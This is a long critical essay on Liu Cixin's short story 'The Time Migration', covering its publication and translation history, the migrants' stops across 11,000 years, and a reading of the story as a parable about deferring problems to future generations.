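# Liu Cixin's "The Time Migration": a story about leaving problems to the future

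## The author, the Chinese publication and the English translation

"The Time Migration" (时间移民) is a short story by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. In the story, a world government can no longer support its population in a failing environment, so it freezes millions of people and sends them into the future. Their leader, called the ambassador, wakes every few centuries or millennia to inspect the world and decide whether the migrants will settle or keep sleeping.

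Liu was born in 1963, trained in hydroelectric engineering and wrote while working as a senior engineer at the Niangziguan power plant, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Liu Cixin*. His first published story, "Whale Song", appeared in the magazine *Kehuan Shijie* (Science Fiction World) in June 1999. He writes hard science fiction, which tries to keep its inventions consistent with known science and explains how they work. His best-known novel, *The Three-Body Problem*, is about a disastrous first contact with an alien civilisation. It ran in the same magazine in 2006, and in 2015 Ken Liu's English version became the first translated novel to win the Hugo Award, the best-known prize in science fiction. English editions print the author's name in Western order, as Cixin Liu.

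Huge collective schemes appear throughout Liu's fiction. In "The Wandering Earth" (2000), humanity turns the planet into a ship to escape an ailing Sun. In *Supernova Era* (2003), everyone over thirteen has less than a year to live, and the adults spend it training the children to take over. The Encyclopedia somewhat tentatively traces this taste for large-scale social engineering to his childhood in the late Mao years. The time migration, the story's state programme for moving part of the population into the future, is a similar scheme.

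### Hibernation and parable

Liu's characters reach the future by hibernation, which in his fiction means freezing a living person who wakes decades or millennia later without having aged. The journey is one-way, so a migrant who dislikes the year 620 can go on to a later one but can't go home or warn the people who sent them. The Encyclopedia calls the technique "a form of very slow Time Travel" in its discussion of *Death's End*, the last novel in the Three-Body trilogy.

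Reviewers tend to call the story's hibernation cryonics or cryogenics. Real cryonics is different and much more speculative, since companies freeze people who have already died and hope that future medicine will revive them. Liu's hibernators are alive when they enter hibernation, and he treats waking them as a solved engineering problem.

The plot of the Three-Body novels requires hibernation. The alien fleet takes about 450 years to reach Earth, so a character can see both the warning and the arrival only by sleeping through most of the wait. "The Time Migration" applies the same technology to a population, with a government choosing who goes.

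A parable is a short story that someone tells or uses to make a general point about conduct. An author may write with no lesson in mind, and readers may still find that the plot fits a case they care about. The lesson is then theirs, and they have to show that the text supports it. Bookreporter's review of *To Hold Up the Sky* comes close to calling Liu's stories parables when it describes them as part allegory and part hard science, as if Aesop had worked with the American science fiction novelist Robert A. Heinlein. But that describes the stories in general and doesn't establish what any one of them teaches. According to the Encyclopedia, Chinese critics class Liu as a "neo-Classicist" who has returned partly to the teaching habits of Chinese science fiction in the mid and late twentieth century. That fiction taught esteem for science and scientists, which is quite different from a lesson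 about how one generation should treat the next.

### The Chinese collection

The story gave its name to a Chinese collection, *时间移民*, a 341-page paperback. Goodreads lists the publisher as 江苏文艺出版社 (Jiangsu Literature and Art Publishing House) and dates the first edition to 1 December 2014. The book's description, on another Goodreads page, summarizes only this story, including its ending, and adds that the migrants are all under 25.

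That date is firm for the book but less helpful for the story, because much of the collection was old. One Goodreads reader rated several of its stories, including "Mountain", "Devourer" and "Contraction". The Encyclopedia dates "Mountain" to the January 2006 issue of *Kehuan Shijie* and "Devourer" to November 2002, and "Contraction" goes back to 1985. The title story could in principle have been old too. The Encyclopedia gives the month of first publication for many of Liu's stories but lists no magazine appearance of "The Time Migration", which is some evidence against an earlier date. However, its list is selective and also leaves out the 2014 collection.

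### The English collection and other versions

Joel Martinsen, who had already translated *The Dark Forest*, the second Three-Body novel, and *Supernova Era*, translated the story into English. His version appeared in October 2020 in a collection of eleven stories by Liu, which Tor published in the United States as *To Hold Up the Sky* and Head of Zeus published in Britain as *Hold Up the Sky*. The book's other translators were John Chu, Carmen Yiling Yan and Adam Lanphier. Some readers think Martinsen was the only translator, probably because Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, credited the whole collection to him when it announced the US publication date of 20 October.

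The same announcement helps explain why the story's English title varies. It lists the story as "Time Migration", without the article, as do some later references. But the list came out before the book and has other mistakes, repeating "Cloud of Poems" and omitting "2018-04-01". LibraryAware's catalogue record for Tor's first edition lists "The time migration" second, after "The Village Teacher". Chinese has no articles, so the original title can't settle which form is right. It also leaves unclear whether the title refers to an event or to people, since 移民 can mean either migration or migrants.

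The French translator, Gwennaël Gaffric, chose a title that refers to the migrants rather than the migration, *Les Migrants du temps*. Actes Sud published the second volume of Liu's complete stories in French under that title in 2022, according to Christian's (2016) *Actes Sud : Exofictions*, a running bibliography on a French science fiction forum. Delcourt published a comic with the same title, by Sylvain Runberg and Serge Pellé, in September 2023. It belongs to a series that adapts fifteen of Liu's stories, according to *La Terre vagabonde*, the Belgian bookseller Standaard Boekhandel's page for the first volume.

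The comic seems to have changed the rules of the journey. According to the trade listing in CDI's *Les Futurs de Liu Cixin*, there are 80 million migrants, and their capsules allow only four wakings and a sleep of at most 1,200 years. In the prose story, the last leg alone is far longer than that. *Hold up the Sky by Cixin Liu* (Deighton, 2021), a review for the British magazine *Interzone*, gives the stops at which the ambassador wakes as 120, 620 and 1,000 years ahead, with a final destination of 11,000. Readers who know the plot only from the comic could wrongly quote its numbers as Liu's.

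Subterranean Press issued an expanded *To Hold Up the Sky* in 2021. The Falmouth Bookseller lists a 1,056-page British omnibus that draws on *Hold Up the Sky* and two other books by Liu, but does not name the stories in it.

The story almost certainly first appeared in English in October 2020, although this is not fully documented. The US publisher's blurb, in Macmillan's *To Hold Up the Sky*, wrongly describes all the stories as new to English. A translation of "Cloud of Poems" had appeared in the journal *Renditions* in 2012 as "The Poetry Cloud". World Literature Today's review, *To Hold Up the Sky by Cixin Liu*, calls some of the stories new. The Encyclopedia's list includes no earlier English version of "The Time Migration".

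### When Liu wrote it

Reviewers and reference works disagree about how old the eleven stories are. The Publishers Weekly and Shelf Awareness (2020) reviews of *To Hold Up the Sky* both present the book as a selection of early work, but the publisher's latest date for a story is close to the year of the translation.

| Source | Dates given for the stories | Room for a story of 2014? |
|---|---|---|
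| Publishers Weekly | early 2000s | no |
| Shelf Awareness | early 2000s | no |
| The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction | 1999 to 2010 | no |
| Deighton | 1985 to 2014 | yes |
| Macmillan | 1999 to 2017 | yes |
| Bookreporter | 2000 to 2017 | yes |

Deighton's range fits best because it ends in the year of "The Time Migration", by far the most recent story in the book. The next most recent, "2018-04-01", dates from 2009. Without "The Time Migration", a range ending in 2010 would make sense, so the Encyclopedia may have overlooked that story. The 2017 in the publisher's range is harder to explain, since none of the eleven stories seems to be that late.

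The opening year, 1985, is the date given for "Contraction". Deighton calls it a date of publication, but if the Encyclopedia is right that Liu was first published in 1999, 1985 is presumably when he wrote the story. If so, it went unpublished for well over a decade, and the same might be true of "The Time Migration".

Two other clues to the story's date are weak. Liu says in his foreword to the English collection that most of its stories came out more than a decade earlier, but this one may be an exception. The first volume of his complete stories in French, *L'équateur d'Einstein* (2022), has a copyright line for 1999 to 2002. "The Time Migration" gives the second volume its title, so it is probably later than 2002 if the volumes follow the order of composition.

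"The Time Migration" probably first appeared in 2014, since nobody has shown an earlier appearance, but the year Liu wrote it is unknown. If that date is right, he published it four years after *Death's End* completed the trilogy that made his name. Tor Publishing Group quotes a reviewer for NPR, the American public radio network, who enjoyed the collection as a time machine, a chance to see what the future looked like from the China of 1985 or 2003. This story probably shouldn't be read that way, given its later date.

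### What Liu says he is trying to do

In his foreword, which Reactor printed in full, Liu says he wants to imagine the relationship between "the Small", meaning human beings, individually and collectively, and "the Great", meaning the universe. He doesn't discuss "The Time Migration" or any other story by name, or draw a moral from any of them.

Liu compares the sizes of humanity and the universe. All of humanity could attend one concert in a space about as large as Shanghai's Pudong district. Rolled into a meatball, the species would measure less than a kilometre across. If the Solar System were the size of a dinner plate, the Milky Way would still be 100,000 kilometres wide. Liu wants to write about "the direct, tangible relationship between people and the universe", in which what happens to one changes what happens to the other. He classes stories about someone who looks up at the stars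 and thinks differently about life afterwards as realism. He admits that, by common sense, no such direct relationship exists, and he calls imagining it the hardest part of his work. He believes in it anyway because the universe began smaller than an atom, with everything in it mixed together, and he thinks the connection still holds. This is loose physics, but it explains the kind of plot he likes.

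"The Time Migration" fits the aim indirectly. The large thing in it is time, and the story is set entirely on Earth. It spans eleven thousand years, which is tiny compared with the ten billion that Liu mentions for the oldest visible starlight but more than twice the length of written history. One person, the ambassador, has to make decisions across that whole span.

An earlier passage of the foreword is more relevant to the story. Liu writes that for most of Chinese history, life changed so little between generations that people assumed it would stay the same and rarely thought about the future. The word "future" appeared mainly in Buddhist texts. Rapid modernisation then showed everyone the future "in vivid detail", and he credits this for the new Chinese interest in science fiction. He adds that humanity faces the crises in these stories together. "The Time Migration" fits this pattern,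 since one government acts for the whole planet.

### How much notice the story received

Reviewers have written very little about "The Time Migration" on its own. Deighton gives it two sentences, one on the premise and one on the dates, without judging it, and picks out "The Thinker" as the most successful story. Shelf Awareness prefers "Contraction" and "The Thinker", and Publishers Weekly includes "The Village Teacher" and "Ode to Joy" among its standouts. ArtReview's *The Hard Sci-Fi of Cixin Liu's Cosmic Operas* alludes to several of the plots but not this one. Macmillan's blurb refers to it in a phrase about humanity beginning anew 10,000 years from now.

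Some critics' remarks about the whole book also suit this story well. The World Literature Today reviewer discusses Liu's use of vast stretches of time, and the Strange Horizons reviewer discusses how he contrasts the vast with the trivial. These remarks describe a general habit of Liu's, so they are weak evidence about this particular story.

Two of the eleven stories won the Galaxy Award, China's leading science fiction prize: "Full-Spectrum Barrage Jamming" in 2001 and "Mirror" in 2004. The reviews and reference works list no award for "The Time Migration". Few Chinese readers on Goodreads single it out. One names it as a favourite, along with "Mountain" and "Devourer". Another, who gave "Mountain" ten out of five, gave "The Time Migration" three out of five and complained that its message was basically that humans are bad.

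## What the migrants find at each stop

The migrants in "The Time Migration" leave an overcrowded, deteriorating Earth and go into hibernation, expecting to wake 120 years later. Their ambassador dislikes what the world has become and picks a later date. After two more disappointments, the ambassador picks a date 11,000 years after departure. The migrants then find a wild Earth and settle there.

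In *Paul Di Filippo Reviews To Hold Up the Sky by Cixin Liu*, from the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Di Filippo traces the story's premise to H. G. Wells's novel *When the Sleeper Wakes*. Liu sends a crowd into the future instead of Wells's single sleeper.

### Who goes

It's unclear how many people migrate. Two Goodreads reviewers of the English edition, Claudia, who read an advance copy, and Mairi, who listened to the audiobook, both give 8 million, so the English text probably does have that number. The French comic adaptation has 80 million, according to CDI. The adapters may have changed the number, but 80 million could still be Liu's original figure. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so 80 million is 8000万 and 8 million is 800万, and a translator could easily drop a zero.

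The age limit of 25 is also uncertain, because it comes only from the Goodreads blurb for the 2014 Chinese collection. The blurb gives the right final date, but English-language reviewers don't mention an age limit. The blurb also doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to the ambassador.

According to the blurb, the government selects the migrants. Two Goodreads reviewers describe the migration as the migrants' own decision: Claudia writes that they chose to be frozen, and Justine that they left because Earth couldn't provide for everyone. Both accounts can be true if the government picked from volunteers.

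Readers learn little about the migrants as individuals. Ola G., who gave the story one out of ten on Goodreads, complains that its characters are "not people, just positions". The ambassador, whom reviewers identify only by title, seems to be an example.

### The timetable

If Deighton counts his dates for the stops from departure, the sleeps between them are as follows.

| Years after departure | Years asleep since the previous stop | What the ambassador decides |
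|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | travel on |
| 620 | 500 | travel on |
| 1,000 | 380 | travel on |
| 11,000 | 10,000 | stay |

The ambassador inspects and rejects three worlds within the first thousand years. The migrants then sleep for another ten thousand years, ten times as long as their first three sleeps combined.

If Deighton's figures are years since departure, the third leap is shorter than the second, so Di Filippo's description of the leaps as getting "vaster and vaster" isn't quite right. His description would fit if the figures were the lengths of the separate sleeps, but the journey would then end 12,740 years after departure. The blurb of the Chinese collection puts the last destination 11,000 years in the future, which supports counting from departure. Macmillan says humanity starts again after 10,000 years, which may be a round number or the length of the last sleep.

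### The first thousand years

In her short Goodreads summary, Claudia says the migrants plan to stay at the 120-year stop but travel on to later dates because the ambassador dislikes that world. She doesn't describe the world or explain what was wrong with it.

Reviewers describe two later scenes in more detail but don't date them. In one, the migrants find the land buried under a smooth artificial surface. Di Filippo quotes the story's description of a "crystalline plane as far as the eye could see" and the line of dialogue that follows, "All the land on Earth is covered in this material". He doesn't say what the material is for or who put it there.

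In the other scene, people have largely given up physical life. TS Chan, reviewing the book on Goodreads, describes a future in which humanity's memories and consciousness are programs in a supercomputer, and people abandon reality for imagined lives in "quantum memory", a form of computer storage based on quantum physics. The migrants would presumably have to do the same to join them.

The two scenes could belong to the same stop, with the crystal as part of the computer, but neither reviewer connects them. Both scenes probably come after the 120-year stop. Di Filippo gives the crystal plane as an example of what the migrants see as their leaps lengthen, and Mairi writes that they find themselves "further and further abstracted from what they know". If each world is stranger than the last, the migrants most likely find the society inside the computer at 1,000 years and the crystal plane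 at either 620 or 1,000. This inference is based on brief reviews and could be wrong.

Another Goodreads reviewer, Wendelle, may be describing the same futures, though she doesn't name the story. She writes of periods in which people live indefinitely with replacement organs, transplanted memories and manufactured bodies, or lose themselves in digital universes. She asks whether it would still matter then that ordinary people can touch grass. Some of this would also suit "2018-04-01", which is about life extension, but the digital universes match TS Chan's account, and the mention of grass fits the ending of "The Time Migration".

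### Why the ambassador keeps going

Accounts of the ambassador's reasons differ. The blurb of the Chinese collection says Earth's environment was unfit for human life at every stop before the last, which is plausible for a planet with no exposed soil. *'To Hold Up the Sky' by Liu Cixin* (2024), a reader's set of short summaries, says the migrants were trying to decide "which human society to join". On that account, people were still living on Earth, and the migrants had to decide whether they wanted to live as those people did.

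Deighton writes only that the stops proved unsuitable "for various reasons", which is consistent with both explanations and suggests that the ambassador didn't reject all three worlds for the same reason. The blurb probably simplifies, since a world whose people live inside a computer is unsuitable for more than environmental reasons.

The migrants may not understand much of what they reject. Mairi describes them as unable to make sense of what they find in the distant future. Justine enjoyed being put in a migrant's position, but found it a bit frustrating that the story shows Earth through the migrants' eyes without explaining how it came to be that way.

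### The wild Earth

After the 10,000-year sleep, the migrants wake to a planet that has returned to wilderness. The World Literature Today reviewer compares its untouched state to that of Earth millions of years ago. The Chinese collection's blurb is slightly more cautious, describing the planet's original ecology as "basically" (基本) restored. The crystal surface is presumably gone, since the land could hardly be wild beneath it.

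The people of the earlier stops also seem to be gone. The blurb describes humanity as at the starting point of a new civilisation, which implies that no old one is left to join. Ola G. thinks the story is about human progress leading to a "self-inflicted demise". A Chinese reader on Goodreads, the one who objected to the message that humans are bad, adds impatiently that they might as well die out. Both remarks suggest that the successor societies destroyed themselves, although neither reader explains how or when. The reviewers also don't explain what happened to the minds in the computer.

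The ambassador finally stops looking, and the migrants begin a new civilisation on the recovered Earth. They can live outdoors, which they couldn't do at the crystal plane, but nobody is there to receive them.

Readers disagree about the tone of this ending. Ola G. calls it a "sickly sweet, unbelievable happy ending" attached late to a nihilistic story. Justine, who counts the story among her favourites in the book, found the ending both sad and beautiful. David Agranoff, a novelist who also reviewed the collection on Goodreads, liked this story best of the eleven. He admits that earlier science fiction had reached the same conclusion, but he thinks Liu gets there in an original way, and he praises the beauty of the closing paragraph.

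## Moving people into the future as a way to put off a problem

Deferral means dealing with a present problem by moving it, or the people who suffer from it, to a later time. Nobody seems to have published a reading of "The Time Migration" as a parable of deferral, so the argument for one has to come from the plot.

Critics have mostly focused on other aspects of the story. Di Filippo calls it an "uncomplicated scenario" and values it for its wonder. Rachel Cordasco, the World Literature Today reviewer, is more interested in its time scale. Michael Feeney, who reviewed the collection for Open Letters Review, writes that Liu's stories "read like parables", but the lesson he takes from them is that small actions can have large effects, which does not fit well with a story about freezing millions of people.

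Still, the programme only makes sense if deferral does. Deighton gives its purpose as relieving environmental and population pressures. To expect that from it, the government has to believe four things:

1. The present can't support all its people.
2. Sending some of them away makes life better for those who stay.
3. A later age will be able to support the people sent.
4. That age will take them in.

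Readers have to accept the overcrowding because it is the story's premise. It is a slightly odd one, since a government that can freeze millions of people, guard them for 120 years and revive them unharmed has a lot of spare energy and engineering capacity, which it might have used to feed those people without freezing them.

### How much room the migrants leave

The relief is easier to check, at least against the real world. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put the world's population at 8,162 million in mid-2024 and projected 8,232 million for mid-2025. The difference is one year's growth:

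- 8,232 million − 8,162 million = 70 million people a year
- 8 million migrants ÷ 70 million a year = 0.114 years, or about 42 days
- 80 million migrants ÷ 70 million a year = 1.14 years, or just under 14 months

If the English readers' figure of 8 million is right, population growth would replace the migrants in six weeks. Even with the French comic's figure of 80 million, it would take little more than a year. The English half of the Goodreads blurb for the Chinese collection mentions a "population explosion", so the story's population may be growing faster than ours, which would make the relief even shorter.

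The blurb's age limit of 25 adds a little to the relief, because people that young have yet to have most of their children. If half of the 8 million are women who would otherwise have had a little over two children each, the programme also prevents about 9 million births in the present. That raises the total relief to about three months of growth, spread over decades. But the programme also takes young workers away from a society already in trouble and leaves the old behind.

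The government could repeat the programme, but to cancel all growth at today's rate, it would have to send nearly nine groups of 8 million every year. If each group slept for 120 years, some 8.4 billion people would be in hibernation by the time the first ones woke. After that, unless the sleepers were kept in hibernation longer, 70 million would wake every year, and the later age would have to absorb the growth that the earlier one had avoided.

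A more charitable reading of the numbers is that the government wanted to make sure somebody survived, in which case the six weeks wouldn't matter. Eight million people are far too few to relieve an overcrowded planet but more than enough to found a new society, and the blurb calls the migrants 远征队伍, which its English half translates as "expedition team". However, Deighton and the Goodreads reviewer Justine both describe the migration as a response to present pressures. On their accounts, the programme is meant to relieve those pressures and fails to do so.

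### Who builds the better future

A later age will be able to support the migrants only if somebody does the work to make that possible. Liu raised this difficulty in *Death's End*. *From Inequality to Immortality*, an essay from the French business school INSEAD, paraphrases a short chapter on hibernation in which people who can pay skip ahead to a paradise while everyone else stays in a depressing present and builds it for them. A reader's notes on the novel, *'Death's End' by Liu Cixin* (2018), summarise the passage similarly and call hibernation the ultimate inequality.

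SFcrowsnest's *Hold Up The Sky by Cixin Liu (book review)* links "The Time Migration" to the Three-Body novels because people in them are also frozen until a better time, though for different reasons. The reviews don't indicate that the time migrants are rich, but they depend on other people's work just as the hibernators in the novels do. Somebody else has to repair the environment while they sleep, and the programme gives nobody a new reason to do it and, if anything, makes it look less urgent.

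In *Death's End* (Liu, 2016), a group of planners argues about when waiting is reasonable. The alien fleet is four centuries away, and Thomas Wade, the head of an intelligence agency, wants to send a probe to meet it at one percent of the speed of light. A NASA expert calls this "a project better reserved for the future". Normally that would be sensible advice, because later engineers would have better rockets. Wade answers that the aliens are blocking research in basic physics, so nobody can count on much further progress and humanity should start at once. Putting off a problem makes sense when the people who inherit it will be better able to solve it. The government in "The Time Migration" seems to rely on this being true without having made sure that it is.

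The narrator of "2018-04-01", the next story in the English collection, makes the same bet for himself. He thinks about embezzling from his company to pay for a treatment that stops ageing, expecting to serve a prison sentence and still have a very long life ahead of him, and tells himself, "The times always get better." Nicole Beck, the Strange Horizons reviewer, is unimpressed and points out that he got the phrase from his girlfriend. Nothing in the phrase explains why the times should improve. Di Filippo thinks Liu's fiction in general presents history quite differently, as "a succession of unpredictable catastrophes and partial, traumatic rebounds". On that view, a migrant to the future might arrive during either a rebound or a catastrophe.

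*Ticket to Tomorrow*, by the Chinese writer Li Angao, is built around this bet. Companies in near-future Beijing sell places in the future, and people queue overnight to enter a lottery for the right to buy one. One draw has 1,500 entrants and 100 winners. Each winner can take a family group of up to eight and choose a sleep of 15 to 60 years. Thirty years is the most popular choice. One entrant, Oliver, expects clean air and better cities by then, and is delighted that he can "skip the revolution" that will produce them. His friend Roland, who has doubts about the idea, never wins. He takes a job in the industry instead, has more children and ages normally.

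In 2068 Roland advises a film star who has slept for three decades and woken to sandstorms. She wants to sleep for another century, even though her body will age by eight to eleven years in that time. According to the report his company gives her, the Earth's ecology could recover in about 100 years if the major economies keep to a treaty, so her plan depends on other people keeping it while she sleeps. She tells Roland that if she does nothing, nothing will change, but going back to sleep only changes when she wakes.

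Li's customers pay to leave for their own benefit, and nobody pretends that their departure helps those who stay. The government in Liu's story needs to claim that leaving does help them, which makes its programme harder to defend.

### What the hosts owe

Even if the migrants wake among people who could support them, those people never invited them, and the government that sent them is long gone. Bill Capossere, who reviewed the book for the website Fantasy Literature, calls the migrants "time refugees". The comparison helps, but there is an important difference. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to send refugees back to a place where they would face threats to their life or freedom, while hosts in the future have no way to send anyone back. They can take the migrants in, freeze them again or let them die.

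The best argument for taking in the migrants is the ordinary duty of rescue. They are alive and helpless, and in a world the size of ours, 8 million of them would add one person for every thousand. A less convincing argument is that the hosts owe them for the relief they once gave the hosts' ancestors. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people can't create debts by handing out benefits nobody asked for, and the hosts didn't ask for this one.

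The duty to rescue has limits too. A society that could easily absorb 8 million people might collapse under 8.4 billion. And if governments expect later people to be kind, they have less reason to solve their own problems. The sleepers aren't to blame for that, so it seems wrong to punish them, but this incentive makes the original decision to send them look worse.

Taking people in can also mean more than letting them wake up. Hosts who live as programs in a computer, as in one of Liu's futures, could sincerely offer the migrants a place that none of them would want. In the reviewers' accounts, only the ambassador refuses, and no future society turns the migrants away. Hosts might also have very little to spare. In *Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition* (2023), the Chinese writer Gu Shi imagines a world with only a billion people left after the Yellowstone supervolcano erupts, and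 with 15 of the 39 cryosleep cities gone.

Wells avoids the problem in *When the Sleeper Wakes*. His hero sleeps for about two centuries and wakes to find that his investments have made him the owner of much of the world. Di Filippo contrasts this "solo sleeper" with Liu's "mass voyagers" and suggests that individuals matter less than groups in Liu's fiction. A single sleeper is a curiosity to his hosts, or in Wells's novel a political problem, but millions of sleepers need land, food and work.

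### Passing the buck

In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), his book on the ethics of climate change, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner describes a more familiar kind of deferral, which he calls intergenerational buck-passing. In the simplest version, generations follow one another without overlapping, and each can do something that benefits itself and harms only those who come later. Burning fossil fuels is roughly like this, since people get the energy at once and much of the damage comes decades or centuries later.

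Almost every generation would be better off if they all held back. But each does better for itself by not holding back, whatever the others do. Later generations can't bargain or retaliate, because they don't exist yet. The first generation has no selfish reason to cooperate, since there was no earlier generation to spare it anything. So each generation passes a growing problem to the next.

People can leave a problem to the future without much malice. In another chapter of *Death's End*, a hospital patient opens a newspaper in the fourth year of the alien crisis and notices that ordinary news is back. The fleet is still coming, but it won't arrive for four centuries, and people have gone back to thinking about their own lives.

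The time migrants differ from Gardiner's victims because they belong to the generation that has the problem, and they take it with them into the future at their own risk. They have to live in whatever future they reach, whereas a generation that burns coal never has to meet the great-grandchildren to whom it leaves the damage.

This makes the migrants' own conduct much easier to defend than simply leaving a problem to others, but it doesn't excuse the government or the people who stay behind, who get whatever relief there is without taking any of the risk. The hosts, meanwhile, have to look after millions of people. It also matters who decided on the migration, which the accounts of the story leave unclear. If older officials picked young people and sent them to look for a solution, the programme is fairly close to what Gardiner describes, except that the young people are already alive.

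### The happy ending

One objection to this is that deferral works in the story. The migrants keep going, and on the fourth try they get a whole planet, which Cordasco calls "pristine and wild". If "The Time Migration" is a parable about leaving problems to the future, its lesson seems to be that people should put them off for longer.

One answer is to discount the ending. The first three stops do read like a story about failure, and Ola G. thinks Liu "belatedly tacked on" the happy ending, which she finds "at once predictable and nonsensical". But this criticism is about how well Liu wrote the ending, and a reader who wants a lesson from the plot still has to include the only stop where the migrants stay. Di Filippo, who liked the story, doesn't criticize the ending this way, though he calls the destination only "tolerable and suitable".

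It's better to accept the ending and examine how it came about. The migrants set out for a date 120 years ahead and couldn't have planned on what they found in the year 11,000. That good result doesn't make their original decision sound, just as Oliver's winning number doesn't make a lottery a good way to plan a family's future. The ambassador's choices are partly defensible, since it can be reasonable to turn down a bad world if you can still try another. But the migrants can't go back to a world they have refused, and every later one might have been worse.

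The ending also depends on the successors being gone. No one is there to accept the migrants, and the land has presumably recovered at least partly because billions of people no longer live on it. A government that planned on this outcome would have been counting on the disappearance of everyone it left behind, including the descendants of the people it was trying to help.

Nobody has solved the original problem of how a large population can live on the Earth without ruining it. The migrants have only reached a time before it arises again. If 8 million settlers increased at today's rate of about 0.86 percent a year, there would be 8 billion of them in roughly 800 years, less than a tenth as long as their last sleep.

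## What the migrants could not know about the future

When the migrants went into hibernation, they didn't know whether the Earth would be habitable when they woke, what people would have become by then, or whether they could come to like the way those people lived. They could have known the answer to one of these questions and still not known the others.

The crystal plane is one condition the migrants could not know about. They need land that can feed them, but at this stop an artificial surface covers all the ground. The ambassador can settle this factual question by looking around.

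How people will live is harder to predict than how nature will change. Before the migrants left, a scientist could have made a reasonable attempt to forecast the climate or the soil, because physics and chemistry don't change. But at another stop people live as programs in a computer, and a forecaster would have had to think of that possibility before judging how likely it was. Missing it would also have made the forecasts about nature unreliable, since people without bodies have little reason to look after farmland.

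The 120-year stop may show the migrants' ignorance about themselves. Claudia, the Goodreads reviewer, says only that the ambassador disliked that world. If that was the whole problem, the migrants could have lived there and might have grown used to it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they can't learn any other way, and that some change what people want. She thinks this is a serious problem for expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. Someone who can't know how good a new life would be can't do this. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends the theory by treating the value of the new life as another uncertainty and assigning probabilities to it.

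To estimate those probabilities, the ambassador could ask the inhabitants whether they are happy. The people in the computer might sincerely say yes, but life there may have changed what they want, so their answer would be weak evidence about whether the migrants would be happy there.

### Why a longer sleep may not help

Waiting reduces ignorance if somebody learns something in the meantime and can act on it. In Gu's story, doctors freeze terminally ill patients and revive them when a new drug exists, and most of them recover. Somebody stays awake to watch for the drug, whereas the time migrants seem to sleep until a date set in advance. According to the Goodreads blurb, the ambassador "fixes time at the year 11000" for the last journey. If the Earth had become suitable in the year 3000, the migrants would apparently have slept through it.

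A long sleep gives the land time to recover, but it also leaves more time for disasters that nobody foresaw and for people to change. Few English speakers can read the English of a thousand years ago, and that is a small change compared with giving up bodies. The migrants' tastes stay the same while they sleep, so they are likely to find each new society harder to accept than the last.

The sleepers also face some risk every year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a war or an equipment failure that kills them all. Their chance of surviving is then:

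- over 120 years: 0.9999^120 ≈ 0.988, or about 99%
- over 10,000 years: 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.368, or about 37%

The migrants can only travel forward, so if they leave a good age, they can never undo the mistake. If they settle in a bad one, they can at best move further ahead, and only if the equipment still works.

Mathematicians study a simpler version of this search, called the secretary problem. An employer sees four candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The strategy most likely to hire the best candidate is to reject the first and then take the next one who is better than everyone so far. This works in 11 of the 24 possible orders, or about 46%. The ambassador's problem is harder, because the ages don't come in random order and nobody knows how many there will be. But the employer uses the early candidates to learn what is on offer, while the ambassador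 seems to compare every age only with the one the migrants left.

### Judging the future by the past

There is a good case for that standard. The migrants went to sleep expecting a human life they would recognise, and the ambassador answers to them. If a government promised people farmland abroad and they arrived to find they could stay only as computer programs, they would want their representative to refuse. Refusing also does the hosts no harm. The ambassador only has to believe that the migrants didn't agree to live as the hosts do, not that the hosts live badly.

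But the inhabitants may be content, and the migrants' children would probably find that world normal. People from the past might also reject our own age. An official of China's Song dynasty who fell asleep a thousand years ago and woke in Beijing today would find the emperor gone, no examinations in the classics, and young women living alone in the city without their fathers' permission. He might well decide to go back to sleep. He would be rejecting a world in which nearly all children grow up, whereas perhaps half died in his own. Most of us would think he had made a mistake, even if some of his complaints were fair. Anyone who judges the future by a standard that rules out the present will probably reject some good futures too.

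Capossere, the Fantasy Literature reviewer, calls the story a neat way of showing "humanity's progression (or not)" over time. He counts it among the better stories in the book, though he finds little human connection in it. He doesn't say which of the later societies, if any, he considers progress. That seems to me an open question, since the ambassador and the people in the computer would answer it differently.

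Liu seems less attached to a human future than the ambassador, who keeps travelling until the migrants find a future in which they can go on living as humans. In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (October 2026), Liu said that artificial intelligence points to the future of Earth's civilization, which "may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful". He was speaking generally, not about "The Time Migration".

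The Chinese journal *Science Writing Review* (2026) printed related remarks that Liu had made at a forum in March. He called handing society over to AI a road of no return, and said that once humans no longer run civilization, there is little point in asking whether the change was evolution or degeneration. He also said that if he rewrote "The Wandering Earth" now, people would have the clear option of escaping disaster by uploading themselves to a small machine, which is close to the life the ambassador turns down. But he worried about what would happen to human culture if most people sank into technological comforts. He made all these remarks about twelve years after "The Time Migration" came out, so they are poor evidence of what he thought when he wrote it.

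### One person deciding for millions

Somebody has to inspect each age before millions of people wake up in it, so sending one person ahead makes sense. It's less clear why that person should also set the final date. The blurb gives that decision to the ambassador and doesn't mention a vote.

The migrants expected to sleep for 120 years, but the ambassador's decisions extended this to 11,000. One defence of these decisions is that the migrants gave the ambassador a general task, to find them somewhere to live. Relatives of an unconscious patient are in a similar position when they try to choose what the patient would have wanted. But they can draw on things the patient once said, and the migrants had probably never discussed whether they would agree to live in a computer.

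The ambassador could have woken a random sample of the migrants and asked what they thought. A sample of 1,000, a tiny fraction of the total, would usually show the whole group's opinion to within about three percentage points. Waking them might be risky, and in the French comic the capsules allow only a few wakings, but reviewers of the prose story don't mention such a limit.

Leaving the choice to one person also means one mistake affects everyone. If the migrants chose individually, some would probably stay at each stop, and a single bad decision couldn't ruin them all. But friends and families would part forever.

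Gu's "2181 Overture", first published in Chinese in 2020, is largely about that drawback. It is written as an introduction to a history of cryosleep, the story's name for hibernation. The introduction is by Dong Lu, a scientist who helped invent the technology. She wakes in 2088 to find that a volcanic eruption has killed most of humanity, and she assumes the book beside her is science fiction. Its author turns out to be her daughter, Fang Miao, who had cancer and slept alongside her. Fang woke first, finished the book and disappeared.

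Dong admits that cryosleep was risky but points out that the people who stayed awake didn't foresee the eruption either. This is a fair defence of the sleepers' judgement, though people who are awake can at least react. The sleepers could do nothing when reactor failures destroyed 15 cryosleep cities and mobs tore down another 20.

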